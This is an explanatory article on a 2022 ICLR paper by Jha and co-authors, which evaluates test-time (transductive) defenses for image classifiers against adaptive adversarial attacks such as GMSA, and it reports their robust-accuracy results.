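# How Somesh Jha and co-authors tested transductive defenses against adversarial attacks

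## Defenses that learn from the inputs they must classify

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2022) tests a family of defenses meant to protect image classifiers against deliberately altered images. These defenses update the classifier on the same images it is about to label, even though an attacker may already have tampered with them. Jiefeng Chen, Xi Wu, Yang Guo, Yingyu Liang and Somesh Jha presented the paper at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Several of the defenses had scored well in earlier tests, but the team built attacks suited to this kind of defense and found that those scores were far too high. One simple defense of their own held up better. Jha is a professor of computer sciences at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and lists adversarial machine learning and privacy as current interests on a university web page.

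### Attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it but a person still recognizes it. In 2018, security researchers put a few stickers on a stop sign, and object-recognition software mistook it for an umbrella, a bottle or a banana. Jha has discussed the problem in a University of Wisconsin–Madison news story about the sign.

Laboratory studies mostly use a stricter version of the problem. The attacker works on the digital image and may change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount called the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

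To find a harmful perturbation within the budget, attackers usually run projected gradient descent, or PGD. Let x be the image, y its true label, f the model and δ the perturbation. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from y. Each step of PGD computes

δ(new) = Π( δ(old) + α · sign ∇L( f(x + δ(old)), y ) ).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. PGD moves each pixel by a small step α in that direction, and the projection Π then cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. After ten or more steps, the model often misclassifies the image.

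Adversarial training uses the same search as a defense. During training, the developer runs PGD against the current model, adds the perturbed images to the training data with their correct labels, adjusts the model to classify them correctly, and repeats. This takes a lot of computation and somewhat reduces accuracy on untouched images. In *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020) report that their ordinary network classified 83.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 6.7% of images attacked with PGD. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 78.7% and 44.3%.

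The figures under attack, 6.7% and 44.3%, are robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Any one attack can miss harmful perturbations, so its result is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may give a lower figure.

For this reason, researchers like to test defenses with a fixed set of strong attacks, usually AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. Two of its four attacks are refined versions of PGD. The third uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and the fourth tries square-shaped changes without using gradients. A defense succeeds only if it withstands all four.

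In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target model computes the perturbation on a different model, hoping it will also fool the target. This works more often than one might expect, because adversarial examples tend to fool several models, even ones with quite different architectures.

### Moving after the attacker

AutoAttack suits static models, which are classifiers whose parameters stay fixed after training. An attacker with a copy of a static model can refine images against it for as long as necessary, then submit them to a model identical to the copy.

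A transductive defense updates the model on the unlabeled test inputs, which may already have been tampered with, before classifying them. The name comes from transductive learning, Vladimir Vapnik's term for learning that uses the particular test set to be labeled. Other researchers use the terms "test-time adaptation" or "dynamic defenses". The approach is practical enough, since many deployed systems already collect inputs and classify them in batches.

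The hope behind transductive defenses is that the defender gains an advantage by learning after the attacker has committed to a set of images. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), including Jha, described this hope in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, a forerunner of the ICLR paper. They also cited Ian Goodfellow's 2019 description of "dynamic models", which keep changing after deployment. In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) called the defender's benefit the "last move advantage". They argued that the attacker always works from a stale gradient, because the model will have changed by the time the image arrives.

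An attacker who tries to foresee the change would also have to differentiate through a whole training run. PGD relies on calculating how a small change in a pixel affects the loss, and against a transductive defense, that pixel also affects the update. Older defenses cleaned up each input with a non-differentiable function and passed the result to a fixed model. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke most of those defenses in 2018 by substituting a differentiable approximation for the cleaning step, but a training run is much harder to approximate this way.

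There were also reasons to doubt these defenses. Wang and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis by David Evans and co-authors, who judged moving defenses promising in principle but possibly ineffective in practice, though they were analyzing defenses that change at random, not ones that learn from the input. A transductive defense can also score well for two different reasons. Few harmful perturbations may exist for it, or the attack may have targeted a model that no longer existed when the images arrived. Robust accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases, but a better attacker could exploit only the second.

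### RMC, DENT and URejectron

Wu and colleagues proposed the defense runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) in the 2020 paper with the CIFAR-10 figures above. The defender attacks the training images in advance and stores the results, with their true labels, alongside the clean originals. For CIFAR-10, the stored set had four attacked images for every clean one.

When a test image arrives, RMC finds its 1,024 nearest neighbors in the store, measuring distance between the images' representations in a deep layer of the network rather than between their pixels. It sets aside the closest fifth of the neighbors to check for overfitting, fine-tunes the network on the rest until performance on the set-aside images stops improving, and predicts the test image's label. It then fine-tunes the network again on ordinary training images to correct any imbalance, and uses the resulting network for the next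 input.

The store needs attacked images because clean neighbors alone would mislead the network. Wu and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an automobile, perturbed so that the network classifies it as a truck. Its clean neighbors are mostly trucks, so fine-tuning on them would only strengthen the error. Attacked images from the same region have many different true labels, so a network trained on them learns that the patterns typical of perturbations do not predict the label, and it comes to rely on other features. In the defense's name, "cleansing" refers to this change, and "masking" refers to the fact that the attacker no longer knows the network's gradients.

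RMC reportedly raised the ordinary network's robust accuracy under PGD from 6.7% to 87.5%, close to its 89.3% on clean images. It also reportedly raised the accuracy of the network adversarially trained with PGD from 44.3% to 80.7%. RMC delayed each prediction by about one second on CIFAR-10 and by 20 to 40 seconds on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

The significance of these figures depends on the attacks used in the tests. Wu and colleagues used PGD and four other well-known methods, but computed all the perturbations on the network before it adapted, so these were transfer attacks. They also filled the store with examples from the same attack they then tested. When they left that attack out and stored examples from the other four, robust accuracy under PGD hardly changed, but under the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, it fell from 85.3% to 63.1%.

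Wu and colleagues also tried to break RMC with knowledge of how it works. One attack, PGD-NN, chose perturbations that would fill the neighborhood with wrong labels, and RMC still classified 75.4% of the images correctly. The other, PGD-Skip, ran PGD on the network as it stood after all the earlier inputs, and robust accuracy dropped to 14.9%. They considered PGD-Skip unrealistic because the attacker would have to see every input and then submit the attack before anyone else's request arrived. They added a variant, RMC+, which also recomputes some of the stored attacks as it runs. When the attacker lagged 50 inputs behind, RMC+ had a robust accuracy between 41% and 52%.

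The objection about access is fair for a public web service. But PGD-Skip does not account for RMC's final update, in which the network adapts to the attacked image before labeling it. If attacking a more recent but still outdated model can cut the defense's accuracy from 87.5% to 14.9%, most of the original figure probably came from the earlier attack targeting the wrong model.

DENT, short for defensive entropy minimization, is the work of Wang and colleagues, and it changes far less of the network. Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which standardize the signals passing through them, then multiply the result by a learned scale and add a learned shift. DENT's gradient steps adjust only these scales and shifts. It has no labels to learn from, so it uses the entropy of the model's own prediction,

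H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the model gives to class c. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes and close to zero when one class has nearly all of it. Lowering it makes the model more confident.

For each batch, DENT computes the predictions, takes a gradient step that lowers their entropy, and repeats. After the last step, it outputs the labels and resets the network to its original state, so, unlike in RMC, nothing carries over to the next batch. The basic version takes 30 steps and uses one set of scales and shifts for the whole batch. The strongest version, DENT+, gives each image its own set and needs only six steps.

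Wang and colleagues reasoned that an attacker pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, while confident predictions lie far from any boundary, so the attacker's optimization and the defense's oppose each other. But the entropy formula does not include the true label, so if an attacked image already lies well inside the wrong class, lowering the entropy only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

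They added DENT+ to adversarially trained models from other groups and tested them with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 82.3% on one model, from 43.2% to 71.8% on another and from 41.4% to 64.4% on a third. The abstract reports this as a gain of more than 20 points, which was very large for this field.

Wang and colleagues also tried attacks tailored to the basic version of DENT. In one, they ran AutoAttack to completion on the static model and submitted only the finished images, so DENT could not adapt during the attack. An adversarially trained model scored 42.0% without DENT and 50.0% with it. In the other, they hid a single attacked image among 15 clean ones to disrupt the batch-wise update, and DENT still outperformed the static model within ten steps. Neither attack searched specifically for images that would remain misclassified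 after the update. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was open to question, because RobustBench, the public ranking that uses AutoAttack, excludes defenses that optimize at test time. They suggested that the field might need a new benchmark with rules for defenses that adapt.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) designed URejectron for an attacker who may replace test inputs with anything. No classifier can get arbitrary inputs right, so URejectron may decline to answer. It learns from the test inputs which of them to refuse, and leaves the trained classifier unchanged.

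The full URejectron algorithm searches for two candidate classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many of the test inputs. The training data do not determine which of the two is right where they disagree, so URejectron rejects every input on which they differ. It repeats the search until no such pair disagrees on more than a small fraction of the remaining test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler version in their experiments. They trained a discriminator, a second model that distinguishes test inputs from training inputs, and rejected inputs that looked too different from the training inputs.

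Unlike RMC and DENT, URejectron comes with a theorem, which applies to classes of models with bounded VC dimension. VC dimension measures how flexible a class is by the largest number of points its models can label in every possible way, using two labels. For example, the models that label everything inside some interval of a line "yes" and everything outside it "no" have a VC dimension of 2. They can produce any labeling of two points, but they can't label the outer two of three points "yes" and the middle one "no", because any interval containing the outer points also contains the middle one.

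Suppose the class has VC dimension d and contains a perfectly accurate model, and there are n training inputs and n test inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is a chance of failure, not a perturbation), two quantities both stay below

ε* = √( (2d/n) · log 2n ) + (1/n) · log(1/δ),

with logarithms to base 2. One is the share of test inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, whatever the attacker has put there. The other is the share of the original test inputs, as they were before any tampering, that it would refuse. For intervals, with n = 10,000 and a 1% chance of failure, ε* is about 7.6%. The attacker may know the training data, the classifier and the algorithm.

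That is a much stronger kind of claim than a score against a list of attacks, but it does not apply to the networks people use on images. A large network can fit almost any labeling of its training set, so d is at least comparable to n. The formula then gives a number above 1, which provides no guarantee.

Goldwasser and colleagues ran modest experiments as a proof of concept. They trained classifiers on eight lowercase handwritten letters. Their adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies, changing a single pixel slightly each time. These near-copies made up half of the test set. In another test, capital letters replaced them. In both tests, with a suitable threshold, the discriminator kept errors low while refusing few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to refuse without using the test set, accepted the misclassified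 near-copies. But the adversary did not try to evade the discriminator, and thousands of near-copies of eight images must be among the easiest attacks to distinguish from ordinary handwriting.

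## Setting the rules and building the attack

The papers on RMC, DENT and URejectron differ in their assumptions about what the attacker can see and when the attacker moves. Chen and colleagues put all three defenses under one set of rules, written as a game, and then designed attacks for that game.

### The one-round game

The game starts with a labeled training set D and a labeled test set V, both from the same source. The defender may train an ordinary classifier F on D as the base model.

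The attacker receives V and changes each image within the perturbation budget. The changed set V′ keeps the true labels, but the attacker sends the defender only the images, U′. The defender runs the transductive defense Γ and obtains an updated model F* = Γ(F, D, U′). A referee who has the labels then measures how well F* classifies U′.

Since the referee scores F* on that batch alone, the defender can produce a different model for every batch and doesn't need one that works in general. In their 2021 forerunner to the paper, Chen and colleagues prove that a defender who picks a model after seeing the images can, in principle, do at least as well as one who must pick beforehand, if only by ignoring the images and returning the base model. They also show that, for two-class problems and a sufficiently flexible class of models, some model always classifies the whole perturbed batch correctly.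 But the defender has no labels for the batch and may have no way of finding that model.

URejectron fits the same game if the attacker may make arbitrary changes and the referee reports errors and refusals separately. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Jha co-authored, combines the two into a single error rate. A refusal counts as an error only if the image is untouched.

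The attacker in this game knows D, F, the full workings of Γ and the true labels of the test images. The attacker also controls every image in the batch. This assumption favors the attacker, since a real service would usually mix one person's inputs with other people's. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, treat control of one image and control of the whole batch as separate possibilities.

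Chen and colleagues call an attack adaptive if it explicitly uses knowledge of Γ. By this definition, even PGD-Skip, the most damaging of Wu and colleagues' own attacks on RMC, is not adaptive, because it ignores RMC's final update.

### Choices that favor one side

Many defenses use random numbers, for example to set a network's initial weights or to choose where PGD starts during adversarial training. The defender draws these numbers after the attacker has moved, and Chen and colleagues treat them as private randomness that the attacker never sees. The attacker can run a copy of the defense, but its random draws will differ, so it will produce a somewhat different model.

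This rule favors the defender, sometimes decisively. The 2021 forerunner gives the example of randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If there are few copies and the attacker knows the noise in advance, the defense is easy to beat. Keeping the noise secret is also common in this field. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, let their attacker know the distribution of the random choices but not the choices themselves.

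A defender may also carry information from one round to the next. RMC does this, but DENT keeps no such state. If the attacker can see the stored models or data, the game is "state-leaking", which favors the attacker. In the non-leaking game, the attacker knows the original base model but must guess everything the defender has learned since. Against RMC, Chen and colleagues had the attacker simulate the defense from round to round and start each new attack from the latest simulated model.

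*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) also assumes that the attacker normally can't see the current weights, because the provider updates the model on its own servers. But the attacker in that paper aims to corrupt the model so that it misclassifies other users' clean images. The game described here doesn't measure that harm, because the referee scores only the images the attacker has changed.

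The evaluator must also decide who controls the order of the inputs. In the naturally ordered game, the attacker must pass batches on in the order they arrive. In the adversarially ordered game, the attacker collects a large pool of images, arranges them in the most damaging order and sends them in batches. Earlier work had considered only natural order, which favors the defender. Chen and colleagues kept natural order for their main experiments and tried attacker-chosen order in a separate test on DENT.

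The main experiments therefore use private randomness, no leaks and natural order. These three conditions favor the defense, so one that fails under them would also fail against an attacker who could see its stored models or rearrange its inputs, and even one that holds up might still fail against that stronger attacker. However, the attacker also controls the whole batch, which makes the test harder for the defense. A defense that fails here might do better in a service where most inputs are clean.

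### Why the attacker's problem is hard

Let N(V) be all the versions of the test set that stay within the perturbation budget, and let L be the attacker's loss, which grows as the model makes worse mistakes. The attacker wants to find

max over V′ in N(V) of L( Γ(F, D, U′), V′ ),

where U′ is V′ without its labels. In words, the attacker looks for the perturbed batch that the defender's model will classify worst after it has learned from that same batch.

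Γ usually solves an optimization problem of its own. If J is the loss that the defender minimizes during the update, the attacker's problem becomes

max over V′ in N(V) of L( F*, V′ ), subject to F* ∈ arg min over G of J( G, D, U′ ).

The second part requires F* to be a model G that minimizes the defender's loss on the training data and the perturbed images. This is a bilevel optimization problem, with one optimization inside another. To know exactly how good a candidate batch is, the attacker has to run the defender's whole update on it. Against a static model, F* would be constant and the problem would reduce to the one PGD already handles.

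Chen and colleagues identify three difficulties. One is that the update is not differentiable in any useful way. Dropping F and D from the notation, the gradient that PGD would need is

dL/dU′ = ∂L/∂U′ + (∂L/∂Γ) · (dΓ/dU′).

The first term measures how a pixel affects the loss while the model stays the same, and it is easy to compute. The second measures how the pixel affects the loss by changing the model. Computing it for RMC would mean differentiating through the neighbor search and the fine-tuning.

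The usual workaround is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues used against the older input-cleaning defenses. The attacker runs the real cleaning function when computing the prediction and uses a differentiable stand-in only for the gradient. The stand-in must be close to the real function. This is easy for image cleaning because the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example.

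A transductive update takes in a batch of images and returns a network. Because its input and output are different kinds of objects, the attacker can't treat the update as if it left the images unchanged, so Chen and colleagues conclude that BPDA does not apply. They also considered neural tangent kernel theory, which approximates the training of very wide networks with simpler mathematics, but found no version that covers learning from unlabeled test data.

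That conclusion does not hold for every defense that optimizes at test time. Croce and colleagues used BPDA successfully on several of them, though they left RMC and DENT to Chen and colleagues. One defense they attacked adds offsets to a network's internal signals and optimizes those offsets for each image. Croce and colleagues ran the optimization as usual, then computed gradients only through the final prediction with the offsets in place. At a budget of 2/255, this attack reduced the defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5.6%, compared with 34.5% under a transfer attack. An attacker can therefore sometimes succeed using only the first term of the formula above.

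The attack is also difficult because the defender trains on the attack set. An attacker can easily find a batch that defeats any one fixed model, but the defender then learns from that batch and produces a different model, which may classify the batch correctly.

Finally, Γ may return a different model each time it runs on the same images, because of the private randomness, so an attack that defeats one model may fail against the next.

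### The Fixed Point Attack

Chen and colleagues first tried the Fixed Point Attack, or FPA, which they adapted from a method for other bilevel problems in deep learning. The attacker starts with an initial model F₀, usually the base model, and in each round i does two things:

1. Use PGD to find the batch Vᵢ that maximizes L(Fᵢ, V′), treating Fᵢ as fixed.
2. Run the defense on the unlabeled images Uᵢ to obtain the next model, Fᵢ₊₁.

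After the last round, the attacker submits the batch that did the most damage to the model learned from that batch. With only one round, the attack is an ordinary transfer attack from the initial model.

FPA is named for the fixed point it is hoped to reach, where the best attack on the current model also defeats the model that the defense learns from it. Nothing pushes the search toward such a point, because FPA chooses Vᵢ for defeating Fᵢ, but the referee will score it on Fᵢ₊₁. If the defense adapts well to each batch, FPA can keep finding batches that defeat the previous model but not the next one.

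### Attacking a whole model space

To get around this, Chen and colleagues relied on the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between models. If a batch really is a strong attack, it should also defeat the models that the defense would learn from similar batches. That suggests a different objective:

max over U′ of min over Ū near U′ of L( Γ(Ū), U′ ).

Ū is any batch close to U′, and the model space is the set of models Γ(Ū) that the defense would learn from these batches. The attacker looks for one batch U′ that works well against every model in this space, including the one it is least effective against.

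Chen and colleagues call this a relaxation, although the new objective is harder for the attack set to satisfy than the original. U′ counts as close to itself, so the model learned from U′ is also in the space, and the minimum loss over the space can't exceed the loss on that model. Leaving randomness aside, a batch therefore scores at least as well on the original objective as on the new one.

The new objective relaxes the link between the attack and the update, so the attacker no longer has to track how each change to U′ alters the model. Instead, the attacker can train a few models on nearby batches, hold them fixed and search for a batch that defeats them all. However, the search may miss a "brittle" attack set, one that defeats the model learned from it but no others. Chen and colleagues accept that such sets may exist, but think they would be hard to find. They call the resulting advice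 the principle of attacking model spaces.

### The Greedy Model Space Attack

No attacker can train a model on every nearby batch. The Greedy Model Space Attack, or GMSA, uses the models that have come up in earlier rounds as a substitute for the full space. Its inputs are the defense Γ, the training set D, the clean test set V, an initial model F₀ and a number T. It then runs as follows:

1. Begin a loop over rounds i = 0, 1, …, T.
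2. Use PGD to find the batch Vᵢ within the budget that maximizes a joint loss over all the models so far, F₀ to Fᵢ. Remove the labels to get Uᵢ.
3. Run the defense on Uᵢ to get Fᵢ₊₁, and add it to the list.
4. Return to step 2 until the last round is over.
5. Compare the rounds by the loss of Fᵢ₊₁ on Vᵢ, and let k be the round where it is highest.
6. Return Uₖ.

Only step 2 differs from FPA. The attack is greedy in that each round takes the best batch against the models found so far, without planning for later rounds. There are two versions of the joint loss. GMSA-AVG uses the average,

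(1/(i+1)) · Σ L(Fⱼ, V′), summed over j = 0 to i,

and GMSA-MIN uses the lowest,

min over j = 0 to i of L(Fⱼ, V′).

GMSA-MIN is closer to the model-space objective, because a batch gets a low score if even one earlier model resists it. With GMSA-AVG, a very high loss on some models can make up for a low loss on another. But every model contributes to the gradient of the average, while the gradient of the minimum comes only from the model that currently has the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues found that GMSA-MIN needed more PGD steps.

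Step 5 matters because later rounds aren't always better. The attacker scores each batch on the model that the defense learned from it, which is the same setup the referee will use. But the defender's randomness is private, so the real defender will run Γ again with different random draws, and the attack must transfer to the resulting model.

GMSA takes much more computation than FPA. In most experiments Chen and colleagues set T to 9, which gives ten rounds, but they set it to 2 for DENT. In round i, GMSA-AVG needs i + 1 gradient calculations for every PGD step, one for each model. They ran these one after another and added up the gradients, because the models might not all fit in memory at once. GMSA-MIN takes i + 1 times as many steps in round i, and each step compares the losses of all i + 1 models.

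For RMC on CIFAR-10, where PGD began with 40 steps, FPA needs 400 gradient calculations per image over the ten rounds and GMSA-AVG needs 2,200. GMSA-MIN takes 2,200 steps, which involve 15,400 loss calculations. All three attacks must also run the defense ten times. Those runs are quick when an update takes a second, but slow when the defense trains a new network from scratch.

### A constructed example

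An invented example shows how the attacks can differ. Suppose the attacker can choose from only three attack sets, A, B and C, and uses the error rate as the loss. The defense has no randomness, and it returns the model FA when given A, FB when given B and FC when given C. The table gives the error rates of three of the models on each set.

| Attack set | F₀ | FA | FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
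| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

On FC, set C causes an error rate of 0.55.

FPA starts with F₀ and picks A, which causes the highest error rate on F₀. The defense responds with FA, on which A causes an error rate of only 0.1. FPA then attacks FA and picks B, which causes an error rate of 0.9, but the defense responds with FB, on which B causes an error rate of only 0.1. The best choice against FB is A, so FPA cycles between A and B and never causes an error rate above 0.1 once the defense has responded. An evaluator who relied on FPA would report a robust accuracy of 90%.

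Both versions of GMSA also begin with A. In the next round they attack F₀ and FA together. The averages are 0.45 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, and the minimums are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6, so both versions pick B. In the third round they attack F₀, FA and FB. A and B now average about 0.57 each and C averages 0.6, while the minimums are 0.1 for both A and B and 0.6 for C. Both versions pick C, the defense produces FC, and the error rate is 0.55. Step 5 selects this round, and the measured robust accuracy drops to 45%. C is never the best attack on F₀, FA or FB alone, so FPA never tries it.

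The example works because FC happens to resemble the earlier models. If C had caused an error rate of only 0.05 on FC, all three attacks would have ended with an error rate of 0.1 after three rounds, even if some fourth attack set could have defeated the defense. The model-space objective guarantees a result because the space includes the model learned from the attack set. GMSA lacks this guarantee because it chooses each batch before that model exists. PGD may also fail to find the best batch in any given round.

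GMSA is therefore a heuristic, and surviving it doesn't show that a defense can withstand other attacks. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because one working attack is enough to break a defense. Chen and colleagues present GMSA as the simplest use of their principle and a baseline for future tests, and they encourage researchers to look for stronger attacks.

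## What the attacks found on four defenses

In 2021 and 2022, Chen and colleagues tested RMC, DENT, URejectron and DANN, and they were the first to try DANN as a transductive defense. In their abstract, they say GMSA broke RMC, DENT and URejectron "even with weak instantiations". The weakest version of GMSA runs for one round and is an ordinary transfer attack. In the detailed results, simpler attacks caused most of the loss in robustness for those three defenses, while GMSA clearly weakened DANN more than the simpler attacks did.

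The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The "static base" column shows the base model's accuracy under AutoAttack without the defense. For the next two columns, the team computed the attacks on a static model and transferred the images to the defense. The DENT row covers one of seven base models. URejectron is missing because it refuses inputs, so a single accuracy figure would not describe it.

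| Defense and base model | Static base | AutoAttack, transferred | PGD, transferred | FPA | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary, MNIST | 0.0 | 97.7 | 98.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| RMC, adversarially trained, MNIST | 87.7 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 58.8 |
| RMC, ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 97.6 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| RMC, adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 44.3 | 77.9 | 71.7 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 39.6 |
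| DENT, adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 58.0 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| DANN, ordinary, MNIST | 0.0 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 6.2 |
| DANN, ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |

### RMC

The team sent RMC 1,000 randomly chosen test images one at a time, so the network kept adapting from one image to the next. With an ordinary base network on CIFAR-10, RMC correctly classified 93.1% of clean images, 94.2% of images under transferred AutoAttack, and 97.6% under transferred PGD. The transferred attacks may have helped RMC, because its store already held PGD-attacked training images with their true labels.

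GMSA-AVG cut the figure to 8.0%, but FPA, which attacks only the latest model, had already cut it to 8.5%. Most of the drop seems to have come from attacking a recent version of the network instead of the original one. In an earlier paper, from 2021, Chen and colleagues also made the attacker's task easier by revealing the network after it had adapted to 100 earlier inputs. In that setting, PGD-Skip, which ignores RMC's final update, still cut RMC's robust accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0.4%. FPA cut it to 0.1%, and both versions of GMSA cut it to zero.

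RMC+, the variant that recomputes some of its stored attacks as it runs, was harder to beat in that setting. On the same kind of network it scored 75.1% under PGD-Skip and 60.7% under FPA, but only 17.6% under GMSA-AVG and 4.8% under GMSA-MIN. So attacking several models at once did lower the score of RMC+. The ICLR paper reports only on the basic version.

RMC also weakened networks that were already fairly robust. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 44.3% on its own and 39.6% with RMC. On MNIST, robust accuracy fell from 87.7% to 58.8%. This is probably because adversarial training generates new attacks on the network as it learns, whereas RMC fine-tunes on attacks computed in advance. That fine-tuning may undo some of the earlier training. RMC did raise the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images, from 83.2% to 90.9%.

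Chen and colleagues repeated the RMC experiment five times with different random seeds. With the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, RMC's robust accuracy under GMSA-AVG averaged 38.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The static network averaged 43.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the gap of about five points is larger than the spread between runs. On MNIST, RMC averaged 57.1%, with a spread of 5.8 points, still far below the static network's 87.9%. They did not repeat FPA, and it differed from the better version of GMSA by at most 1.2 points in the main experiment, so these results don't show which attack is stronger against basic RMC.

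### DENT

For DENT, the team took seven adversarially trained networks from other groups, added DENT+ to each, and attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The base model in the table comes from Dongxian Wu and co-authors, a different group from the designers of RMC. On its own it had a robust accuracy of 58.0%. With DENT, the figure depended heavily on how the team ran the attack:

- 78.8% when they ran AutoAttack directly through the defense, as Wang and colleagues had done.
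- 64.4% when they ran AutoAttack on the static model and transferred the images.
- 59.3% under FPA, the most damaging attack on this model.

The other base models showed the same pattern. Across all seven, DENT appeared to add between 21 and 27 points in the first test and between 4 and 8 in the second. Under the most damaging attack it added at most 2.4 points, and one model did slightly worse with DENT. Even these small gains are uncertain, because the static figures come from AutoAttack and the lowest DENT figures come from attacks based on PGD. If those attacks are slightly weaker than AutoAttack, DENT will seem to help a little even if it doesn't.

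Transferred PGD did about as well as GMSA against DENT, with 59.5% compared to 59.6%. It never ran DENT's update, but its loss function was chosen for DENT. An image that is only barely misclassified may be classified correctly after the update, but a confident error will probably remain, so the attacker should look for confident errors.

Chen and colleagues wanted to maximize the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong class. They found this hard to do directly, so they worked with the raw scores Z that the network computes before converting them into probabilities. For an image with true class y, PGD maximized

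max over k ≠ y of Z(k) − Z(y),

which is the lead of the best wrong class over the true one. They ran this search from five random starting points. They then ran it nine more times, each time aiming at a different one of the nine wrong classes. From the 14 resulting images, they kept the one that the network misclassified with the highest probability.

DENT resets to the same base model each time and adjusts little of it. This would explain why the attacker gained so little by simulating the update with FPA and GMSA.

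### Why transferred AutoAttack flatters a defense

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the model already misclassifies it or if none of its attacks succeeds. This makes no difference when the evaluator tests the same model that AutoAttack attacked. In a transfer test, however, the defense receives many unaltered images. Croce and colleagues noticed this problem in the evaluations of several defenses. They also pointed out that AutoAttack doesn't try to make an error more confident once it has found one, so even the successful images may be weak attacks on a different model.

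Croce and colleagues' examples include SODEF, a defense that passes a network's internal signals through a differential equation designed to damp small disturbances. They used an adversarially trained base model with a robust accuracy of 53.9%. Against AutoAttack images transferred from that model, SODEF scored 60.9%, an apparent gain of seven points. They then ran an improved version of PGD on every image and transferred the perturbed images even when the base model still classified them correctly. SODEF's score fell to 52.2%, slightly below the base model's.

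They found smaller effects on two other defenses. Transferring the unsuccessful perturbations as well lowered one defense's robust accuracy from 69.2% to 65.9%, and a similar change in the attack lowered the other's from 67.0% to 63.9%.

Croce and colleagues did not test DENT, so applying their point to it is an inference. Chen and colleagues say they used the standard version of AutoAttack. Dongxian Wu's model classified 85.7% of the clean images correctly and 58.0% after AutoAttack, so AutoAttack caused new errors on 27.7% of the images. If the default setting was on, the other 72.3% reached DENT unaltered. That would help explain why DENT scored 64.4% in this test and 59.5% under PGD, which perturbed every image. The rest of the difference could come from the search for confident errors, but the published figures don't separate the two effects.

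### An attacker who sorts the inputs

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues let the attacker choose the order in which DENT received images. The attacker could collect up to 256 images at a time, perturb them, sort them by label and send them to DENT in batches of 128. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a sorted batch would contain images from only about half of them.

This made all seven models less robust with DENT than without it, by between 2.5 and 7.7 points. The largest gap was on Dongxian Wu's model, where robust accuracy was 50.3% with DENT and 58.0% for the static model. Sorting lowered DENT's robust accuracy even when the attack was weak. Under transferred AutoAttack, its score on Wu's model fell from 64.4% in the original order to 58.0% after sorting.

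The likely reason is a second term in DENT's loss. If DENT only minimized entropy, it could succeed by confidently giving every image the same label. To discourage this, its loss also includes

Σ s(c) log s(c), summed over the classes c,

where s(c) is the total probability that the network gives to class c across the batch. The sum is smallest when every class gets the same total, so the term favors an even spread of labels. In an ordinary batch, which has roughly equal numbers from each class, this fits the true labels fairly well.

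In a sorted batch, however, DENT can lower its loss by moving images into classes that are not in the batch. Suppose that 128 images come evenly from five of the ten classes and that DENT labels them all correctly with complete confidence. Each of the five totals is then 25.6, and the term is log 25.6, or about 3.24, per image. If DENT instead spread its labels evenly over all ten classes, the term would be log 12.8, or about 2.55. Chen and colleagues don't give this explanation, and they did not test DENT without the term.

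Jha and his co-authors write that they can "completely break DENT" in this setting. The phrase is fair if it means that DENT no longer adds robustness. But it makes the attack sound more successful than it was, since the best of the seven models still classified more than half of the attacked images correctly.

### DANN

Domain adaptation is the problem of training a model on labeled data from one source so that it works on unlabeled data from another. For example, a developer might use labeled studio photographs of products to train a model that classifies phone snapshots. A domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, does this with three parts. An encoder turns each image into an internal representation, a predictor uses the representation to assign a label, and a discriminator uses it to predict which source the image came from. Training adjusts the encoder to make the predictor more accurate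 and the discriminator less accurate. If this works, the representation keeps the information needed for labeling without the differences between the sources.

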